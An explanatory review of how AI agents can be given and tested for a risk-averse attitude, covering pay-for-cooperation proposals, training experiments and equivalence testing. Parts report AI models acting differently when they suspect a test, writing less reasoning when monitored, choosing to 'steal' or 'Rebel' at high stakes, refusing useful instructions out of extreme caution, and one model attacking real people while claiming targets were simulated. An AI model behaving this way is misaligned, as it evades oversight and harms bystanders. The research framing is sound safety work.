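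This ceiling on utility is one reason Thornley and MacAskill recommend CARA over other kinds of risk aversion. Another is that a CARA agent doesn't take bigger risks as it gets richer. That also makes its choices easier to reward correctly, since the trainer doesn't need to know how much money the AI thinks it has or whether it counts money that other copies of it receive.

They also think an AI would be unlikely to reason its way out of CARA. Some risk-averse agents will accept a gamble if they can repeat it often enough, but a CARA agent that turns down a gamble once will turn down any number of independent repetitions. For example, a CARA agent that values a 50% chance of $100 at $38 would rather take a sure $40. If it faces that choice 100 times, taking every gamble has about a 97% chance of earning more than the sure $4,000, but the agent values the 100 gambles at only $3,800 and takes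 the sure money.

That would be a poor way to manage a client's business. Thornley and MacAskill therefore want the AI to be cautious about its own wealth, and suggest designing its pay so that it takes whatever risks its user wants with the user's money. Hedge funds do something similar when they structure bonuses so that cautious traders take more risk with the fund's money. The proposal only works if training can make the AI cautious about its own wealth without changing how it handles risk for the user.

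Too much aversion creates a different danger. Suppose the AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α at 0.01 it cooperates, but with α above about 0.07 it steals, because the higher chance of getting something outweighs the larger amount. Too little aversion mainly makes cooperation expensive. With α at 0.000001, the offer needed to secure cooperation rises to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which Thornley and MacAskill think could still be worth paying for a very capable AI. They treat 0.01 as an illustration and expect a wide range of values to work.

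The hardest objection is that CARA limits how good an outcome can be but not how bad. With α at 0.01, an agent would give up a nearly certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000. An AI with this attitude towards human welfare might refuse useful instructions, or do something drastic, to avoid a tiny risk of disaster. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI could use its payments to reduce the harm from many disasters, and that developers should have it follow instructions within limits instead of maximising welfare. They concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem when the original risk is very low.

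They have better answers to some other objections. Outsiders might try to bribe a risk-averse AI, but beyond a few hundred dollars an offer's credibility matters much more to it than the amount, and its developer can make its own offers credible by building a record of paying. A very powerful AI might be too sure of success to accept any deal. They agree, but they expect weaker AIs to come first and think paying those for safety research would still help. The training might also make an AI timid in general, which they suggest checking by experiment.

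### Telling a model what to want

The easiest way to give a model a specification is to put it in the prompt. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adopt the preferences a prompt gives them and whether they can describe the preferences they already have. The study used four medical tasks, such as deciding whether a patient has diabetes. A model estimated the probability of illness and, separately, chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision.

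Together, those two answers show how the model trades off different mistakes. If missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring isn't an option, the model should diagnose illness whenever the probability is above 20%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold should be 10%. A model with that stated preference isn't following it if it rules out illness in patients who have a 15% chance of being ill.

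The models' stated costs matched only 24% to 60% of their decisions. Costs that Yamin and colleagues inferred from the decisions matched 61% to 82%, though this comparison favors the inferred costs because the researchers fitted them to those same decisions. Still, 24% is below the roughly 33% expected from guessing at random among the three possible decisions.

Telling the models which costs to use usually moved their decisions in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. The costs implied by the decisions moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for OpenAI's GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and in 25% at minimal effort. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

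Adding a probability to the prompt also changed the preferences that the models' decisions implied. Models deferred less, as if deferring had become a worse option, even when the number was their own earlier estimate from the same evidence. This is probably the most relevant result for experienced gambles, because a model could meet a specification when the prompt states the odds and depart from it when the model has to rely on an estimate that isn't in the prompt. But the study measured how models weigh medical errors, which isn't the same as their attitude to risk.

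### Training on examples and preference pairs

A prompt affects a model only while it is in the context, so a developer may prefer to change the model's weights. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to enormous ones. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on text descriptions of gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on gambles with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In the larger gambles, a "Cooperate" option offered a higher chance of a moderate prize, and a "Rebel" option a lower chance of a vast one.

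| Method | Share of "Cooperate" choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Imitating worked examples | About 70% |
| Imitating worked examples, some with tied options | About 70% |
| Preference pairs (direct preference optimization) | 52% |
| Adding a steering vector | 39% |

The effects also appeared in four other models from three families. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution carries over only partly and isn't yet reliable enough to be a failsafe, since even the best models took the "Rebel" option about a third of the time.

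The jump in stakes is less demanding than it sounds, because a CARA agent with α at 0.01 gets practically the same utility from $10,000 as from the largest prize in the test. The right choice therefore depends almost entirely on the chances of winning and losing. A model that had learned to ignore the size of large prizes would do equally well at any stakes above a few thousand dollars. The remaining failures are more worrying as a result, because they suggest the models hadn't fully learned to ignore prize size.

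The caution also partly spread to computing time, lives saved and a user's money. Whether this is a success depends on the specification. Thornley and MacAskill want the AI to be cautious about its own resources, but an agent that applied the same curve to lives, with α at 0.01 per life, would rather save 70 people for certain than take a 50% chance of saving a million.

Imitation did best here, but the results of both imitation and preference pairs depend on the format of the choice. When *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* replaced the menu of gambles with a budget to divide, models trained with Zhang and colleagues' methods often put the whole budget into the gamble.

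Buchanan and Foster trained a model towards an exact number. Each portfolio in their task had a stated expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, and its value was

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a larger β means more aversion. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated how strongly an agent with the target β should favour one over the other. They then adjusted the weights of Llama 3.1 8B until the gap between its scores for the two answer letters matched.

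On new pairs, a model with a target β of 0.0001 behaved as if β were 0.000087, and one with a target of 0.0045 behaved as if it were 0.00456. For a portfolio with a 10% expected return and a 30% standard deviation, the second error raises the penalty for risk from 4.5 to 4.56 percentage points, which hardly matters. Buchanan and Foster say that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals, but by the standard errors they report, both fall just outside.

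Both targets were less cautious than the untrained model, whose β was about 0.009, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can make a model more cautious. Hitting the target also didn't remove every fault. After training towards 0.0045, adding a clearly worse third portfolio affected the model's choice between the original two more than it had before training.

A developer of proxy agents would need a different risk setting for each user. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model that takes the desired risk level as an input and can adjust to levels it didn't see in training. But risk in that line of work usually means a rare harmful response, so the same setting might not control how an agent gambles with money.

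### What described gambles leave unknown

In these experiments, all training on gambles used prompts that described the options' odds or spread. A model that has learned to apply a CARA formula to stated probabilities might also apply it to its own estimates, but those estimates could be poor. Ge and colleagues found that conversational models chose much less consistently when they saw lists of payoffs instead of stated odds. A model could therefore keep the intended α and still make choices that look reckless or timid.

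An agent that learns from outcomes also has to decide how much to experiment. Trying a risky supplier once may make sense even if the first order isn't worth the risk on its own, because what the agent learns could improve many later orders. Two agents with the same α can differ in how often they experiment, and the one that gives up after a single bad result will look more risk-averse. A specification for such an agent could allow a fixed amount of experimentation, separate from its rule for ordinary choices.

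Later training could also undo the attitude. If a developer trains a model on CARA examples and then rewards it for passing a profit target, the reward encourages the model to gamble whenever the sure option falls short of the target. Thornley and MacAskill raise this problem for their own proposal to train AIs on lotteries with real prizes. They add that trainers can reward lottery choices accurately only if they know what odds the AI assigns, so an AI might learn to be cautious "at the roulette table" and nowhere else.

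Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning (PARL) leaves the ordinary rewards unchanged and pays the AI an amount that depends on them. In a simple version, an AI with no money receives −100 × ln(1 − 0.9r) dollars for a reward of r, so a reward of 0.5 pays about $60 and a reward of 1 pays about $230. A sure reward of 0.5 and an even chance of 1 or 0 have the same expected reward, so training favours neither. In dollars, the choice is between a sure $60 and an even chance of $230 or nothing, and a CARA agent with α = 0.01 is also indifferent between them. Risk-neutral training on reward therefore favours the same choices that CARA favours over money. Nobody has to know the odds, because the environment supplies the outcomes.

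PARL needs rewards with more than two possible values, because cautious and bold agents both try to pass if the only outcomes are pass and fail. The match with CARA also assumes that training maximises expected reward, which GRPO can prevent by dividing by the standard deviation.

A deeper problem is that an AI could ignore the payments. They depend only on the reward, so an AI that cared only about doing its tasks well would behave in training exactly like one that had learned to be cautious about money. A high reward during training therefore wouldn't show which of the two PARL had produced. Nobody appears to have tried PARL on a language model.

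## Testing whether an agent meets its risk specification

An agent can have exactly the risk attitude its developer asked for and still turn down good gambles when it has to learn the odds from the outcomes of its own choices. To catch this, a tester has to measure the same attitude in several ways and compare each measurement with a target chosen beforehand.

In an invented example, a repair shop's agent buys broken laptops. Half of one supplier's laptops turn out to be repairable and earn the shop $100 each, and the supplier takes the others back for free. The agent can instead skip a laptop and spend the time on a job with a fixed fee. The shop wants the agent to act with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) over the shop's profit, with α = 0.01 per dollar.

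### Setting the target and the tolerance

Under this specification, one of the laptops has a certainty equivalent of $38. No real agent will match that exactly, so the tester has to decide how large an error to accept. With a tolerance of $4 either way, the agent passes if its certainty equivalent is between $34 and $42, which corresponds to an α between 0.0138 and 0.0065. The tester should write down the tolerance before the first trial, because anyone who has seen a result of $43 will be tempted to call $5 close enough.

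A tolerance of $4 makes no sense for a gamble worth 50 cents, but the range of α applies to every gamble:

| Gamble | Expected value | Target certainty equivalent | Acceptable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $1 | $0.50 | $0.499 | $0.498 to $0.499 |
| 50% chance of $100 | $50 | $38 | $34 to $42 |
| 10% chance of $100 | $10 | $6.53 | $5.64 to $7.53 |
| 90% chance of $100 | $90 | $84.14 | $81.13 to $86.52 |
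| 50% chance of $10,000 | $5,000 | $69 | $50 to $107 |

The $1 gamble is useless as a test because a risk-neutral agent's valuation would differ from the target by only about an eighth of a cent. The $10,000 gamble easily distinguishes a risk-neutral agent from one that meets the target. The 10% and 90% gambles test for underweighting of rare outcomes, which would make the agent value the 10% gamble too low and the 90% gamble too high.

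### Matching the gambles

The tester then presents each gamble as stated odds, as a list of 100 past payoffs and as a series of live rounds with feedback. For the self-report, the tester asks the agent what sure amount it would value as much as the gamble. The tester should keep the currency, the sure amounts and the owner of the money the same throughout, and vary the order of the options.

Lists must contain exactly the right number of wins, and even then the correct certainty equivalent can shift slightly. If an agent starts out thinking every success rate is equally likely, its best estimate after 10 wins in 100 is 11/102, or 10.8%, which raises the correct certainty equivalent from $6.53 to $7.06. After 50 wins in 100, the estimate is exactly 50%, so the correct certainty equivalent stays at $38.

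Every trial should start in a fresh conversation, without notes from earlier trials. A whole session of live rounds counts as one trial, because each choice depends on the results before it. The tester should announce the last round before it starts and record only the choice made in that round, because in earlier rounds an agent may be right to try a gamble just to learn about it.

### How many trials

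Suppose the tester offers the laptop against a fixed fee of $38 in two formats and compares how often the agent takes the laptop. If p is the typical share and d is the smallest difference worth detecting, the number of trials needed in each format is about

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d (80% power). Detecting a 10-point difference near 50% takes about 390 independent trials per format, and a 5-point difference takes four times as many. With only 50 trials per format, a real 10-point difference would reach significance about 17% of the time.

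Repeating one prompt 390 times gives a precise estimate of how the agent responds to that wording. A tester who wants to know how the agent behaves in general should use many wordings. Because answers to the same wording tend to agree, the analysis should not treat them as independent.

Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the two formats agree. Suppose the agent takes the laptop in 25 of 50 trials with stated odds and in 30 of 50 after live feedback. The difference isn't significant, but its 90% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +26 percentage points, so the results are compatible with both perfect agreement and a 25-point gap. A tester who treated "not significant" as a pass could pass almost any agent by running very few trials.

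An equivalence test starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the agent passes only if the data rule that out in both directions. The tester checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the tolerance. The level is 90% because the test allows a 5% error on each side. If the agent takes the laptop in 50% of 1,000 trials in one format and 52% of 1,000 in the other, the interval is about −2 to +6 points, which is inside a tolerance of 10 points. With that tolerance, about 430 trials in each format give an 80% chance of passing when the agent's true rates are the same in both.

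The same method works in dollars. With a tolerance of $34 to $42, an interval of $37 to $41 is a pass and one of $20 to $28 is a fail. An interval of $32 to $44 is inconclusive, so the tester needs more trials. With enough trials, an agent can show a statistically significant difference from its target and still pass, because the difference is within the tolerance.

### Passing on stated odds, failing on live feedback

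Now suppose the shop's agent has an α of exactly 0.01 and reasons perfectly from whatever it has seen. In each live session it has 100 rounds with two buttons. One shows a fixed fee, and the other stands for the laptop and has no label. The agent initially thinks every success rate equally likely, sees only the payoff of the button it presses, and always presses the one it values more for the next round. These are its calculated results, leaving out random noise:

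| Measure | Certainty equivalent for a 50% chance of $100 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | $38 | Pass |
| Stated odds | $38 | Pass |
| List of 100 payoffs, 50 of them wins | $38 | Pass |
| Live rounds, only the chosen button's payoff shown | About $24 | Fail |
| Live rounds, both payoffs shown, with 50 wins in 100 | $38 | Pass |

To see where the $24 comes from, suppose the fixed fee is $25. The agent starts with an estimate of 50%, so it values the laptop at $38 and tries it. In half of the sessions, the first laptop earns nothing. The agent then lowers its estimate to one in three and its value for the laptop to just under $24, so it takes the $25 in every later round. In roughly another 12% of sessions, it switches to the fee later, after a run of bad luck. About 38% of sessions end with the agent still choosing the laptop. If the fee is $23, one early loss doesn't make the agent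 switch, and about 62% of sessions end with the laptop. The certainty equivalent is the fee at which this share crosses 50%, which is about $24.

Showing both payoffs removes the gap, so the cause is the hot stove effect. The tester can confirm this by asking the agent to estimate the odds. In the sessions that ended after one loss, it would answer one in three, which would make $24 the correct price. If showing both payoffs had not closed the gap, the tester would try the other controls, such as shuffling the list or describing the frequencies the agent had seen.

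The right fix depends on the diagnosis. Someone who took the $24 as a measure of the agent's risk attitude would infer an α of about 0.026 and might train the agent to take more risks. That would make it worse at the choices it currently gets right when it knows the odds. Requiring the agent to try each option several times before settling on one would address the actual problem.

A tester who relied on only self-report or only described gambles would have approved this agent. Relying on one format can also lead a tester to wrongly reject an agent. One character-trained Qwen model looked much less cautious when choosing from menus of gambles than during a longer piece of work. A tester who used only small sums of money would approve nearly any agent.

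### Tasks that state no odds

An agent that passes with buttons may still fail in its ordinary job, so the next test puts the gamble there. The tester scatters the results of 100 past laptops, 50 of them repaired, through the shop's invoices and emails, then has the agent choose between another laptop and jobs at various fees. The odds appear nowhere in the files, but the tester wrote the records and so knows that the right certainty equivalent is still $38. If the agent fails here after passing with a tidy list, the tester can ask it how many laptops were repaired to see whether it misread the records.

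Researchers can also observe risk-taking without stating odds by having models play games. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players hold two private cards and bet before and after shared cards appear. They recorded how often each model chose to put chips in before the first shared cards, and how often it raised the bet then.

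Each model first played against copies of itself, in 30 sessions of 100 hands. GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands and raised in about 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered 18% to 23% and raised in 6% to 15%. These differences were larger than the variation between sessions of the same model. When all six models sat at the same table, GPT-5.4 played even more hands and won 31% of all hands, while Gemini played even fewer and won 8%.

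Rong and colleagues then raised the larger of the two forced bets from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200, while players still started with 1,000 chips. The share of hands Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered fell by about 5 percentage points with each increase. GPT-5.4 kept entering hands but cut back more on raising, while Gemini hardly changed. In another test, one player started with only 500 or 100 chips. Most models played more carefully with fewer chips, unlike the models in Lee and colleagues' slot-machine games that increased their bets after losing.

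These rates are hard to turn into a risk attitude. Whether a hand is worth playing depends on the cards, the opponents and the size of the bets, and Rong and colleagues did not calculate what a risk-neutral player would have done. A model that folds good hands might be cautious, or it might be bad at poker. Raising isn't always the riskier move, since it can make the other players fold. The right strategy also changes when the forced bets grow, so a model can play differently without becoming more or less cautious. The study is good evidence that models have different styles of play, but a tester couldn't use it to check an α.

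The models also decided each hand from the current state of the game alone, so they could not learn from earlier hands. The test therefore covers odds a model has to estimate, but not odds it learns from outcomes.

Rong and colleagues are careful to treat each 100-hand session as a single observation, so a model's 30 sessions count as 30 results, not 3,000. But they conclude that four of the models kept their styles at the mixed table, on the grounds that the changes were not statistically significant. With 30 sessions per setting, the study could have missed fairly large changes. An equivalence test on the same data would test whether the styles stayed the same.

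### Stakes nobody can pay for

A tester can actually pay out a $100 prize but not a billion-dollar one, and can't safely offer a model a real chance to seize power. Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark around this limit. They expect future AIs to be hard to fool with pretend gambles, so training might have to use real resources, which is affordable and safe only in small amounts. Researchers could therefore train models on prizes up to $100 and choose between versions using prizes up to $1 million, but could use higher stakes only in the final test. Other testers would do well to keep their final test separate too, because a test is no longer useful once someone has adjusted the model to pass it.

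The highest stakes were also hard to make believable. Models tended to point out that a prize of around 10⁷⁷ dollars makes little sense when the world economy is so much smaller. The researchers added an instruction to treat such sums as standing for a correspondingly huge amount of resources. A model's choice about such a prize may be weak evidence of what it would do if the opportunity were real.

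Models were also much better at recognising the right answer than at choosing it. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model to judge answers, and it rated risk-averse reasoning above the alternative in 99.6% of pairs. Their best models trained to make the choices themselves were right only about 70% of the time.

CARA makes extrapolation somewhat easier to check, because the target answer for a 50% chance of a prize is $69 whether the prize is $1,000 or $1 million. If an agent's answer stays at $69 across that range, the tester has some reason to expect the same at higher stakes. If it rises to $90 by $1 million, the agent has not learned the right curve and will probably do worse at higher stakes. The tester can also pay out some of the small prizes and check that the agent chooses the same way when the money is hypothetical.

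For the most dangerous choices, the right measure is how often the agent takes the catastrophic gamble, not an average. If it never does so in n independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a catastrophic gamble, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million. These limits apply only to situations like the ones in the test.

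### When a model suspects a test

All of this assumes that an agent behaves in a test as it would at work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

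Searching a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test will miss some cases. As 凤凰网 also reports, newer models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, and OpenAI found that its agents write less reasoning when they know a monitor is watching. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead examined the internal activity of six models. In every model, a simple classifier could use this activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance.

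How a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test is much less clear. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that suspicion could bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. A gamble with pretend money has the same problem. A model might choose cautiously because it expects the examiner to approve, or it might treat the question as arithmetic and pick the option with the highest expected value.

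The evidence on whether suspecting a test changes other behaviours is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and in 39% of its other runs. But one model that suspected a test reasoned that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, decided that the test probably called for pouring the liquid, and poured it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that added or removed remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning. One found that this changed how often models took covert actions, while another found at most small effects on their answers.

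Developers' own figures don't resolve this. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model's awareness of a test had shaped a choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic said little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

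A tester can measure how suspicion of being tested affects a model's risk attitude by offering the same gamble in three versions, described as a test, as real business, and without saying which it is. If the certainty equivalents pass an equivalence test, suspicion is less of a worry for that gamble, though a model that doesn't believe the claim of real business could still spoil the comparison. Rong and colleagues could not make this comparison because their prompt told every model that the poker game was a closed research task with no real money.

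Evidence from a security incident suggests that testers should count a reckless choice even if the model wrote that the money wasn't real. During one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it believed it was in a simulation.

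### Testing again

A pass applies only to the model and memory that the tester examined. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a small set of conversations that had nothing to do with gambling, and this changed how much it staked, so any further training is a reason to repeat the test. The repeat should use new gambles, because a model that has seen the old price lists may have learned the right answers without adopting the risk attitude behind them. Wang and colleagues list overfitting to evaluation benchmarks among the known problems of post-training.

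An agent's memory can change its choices even when its weights stay the same. In Nakayashiki's experiments, one note about an unlucky failure led some models to choose the worse tool. The shop could save a copy of its agent's notes after every hundred purchases and run the test from each copy. Each trial of a copy would start a new conversation with the same saved notes, so the trials would be independent. If the certainty equivalent falls from $38 towards $30 as the notes build up, the tester can delete the notes about losses and see whether the figure rises again.

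An agent right at the edge of the tolerance has at most a 5% chance of passing a single equivalence test. If the developer tests it ten times and reports only the best result, that chance can rise to about 40%. The tester should therefore schedule the tests in advance and report every result. A newer version of a model can be more likely to suspect that it is being tested, which would look like a change in risk attitude. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which describes a method for tracking such changes over time, calls awareness of being tested "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument" and measures it alongside the behaviour.

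### What developers report

System cards, the long documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model, would be a natural place to report risk attitudes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, but its table of contents lists no section on risk attitudes or gambles. The closest sections cover the model's character traits, its preferences between tasks, and how it trades off its own welfare against being helpful. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a detailed review of the next card, has no heading on the topic either.

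The 5.1 card reports that when Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, the concern the model raised most often was whether its self-reports were valid, since it might give positive answers only because of its training. An agent that calls itself careful with money might likewise say so only because of its training.

Developers already have much of what they need to measure risk attitudes. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted how often it misbehaved. A developer could add choices between a sure payoff and an uncertain one to a similar simulation, and have the model learn the odds from its work. The developer could then publish the model's certainty equivalents from these choices alongside those from choices with stated odds.
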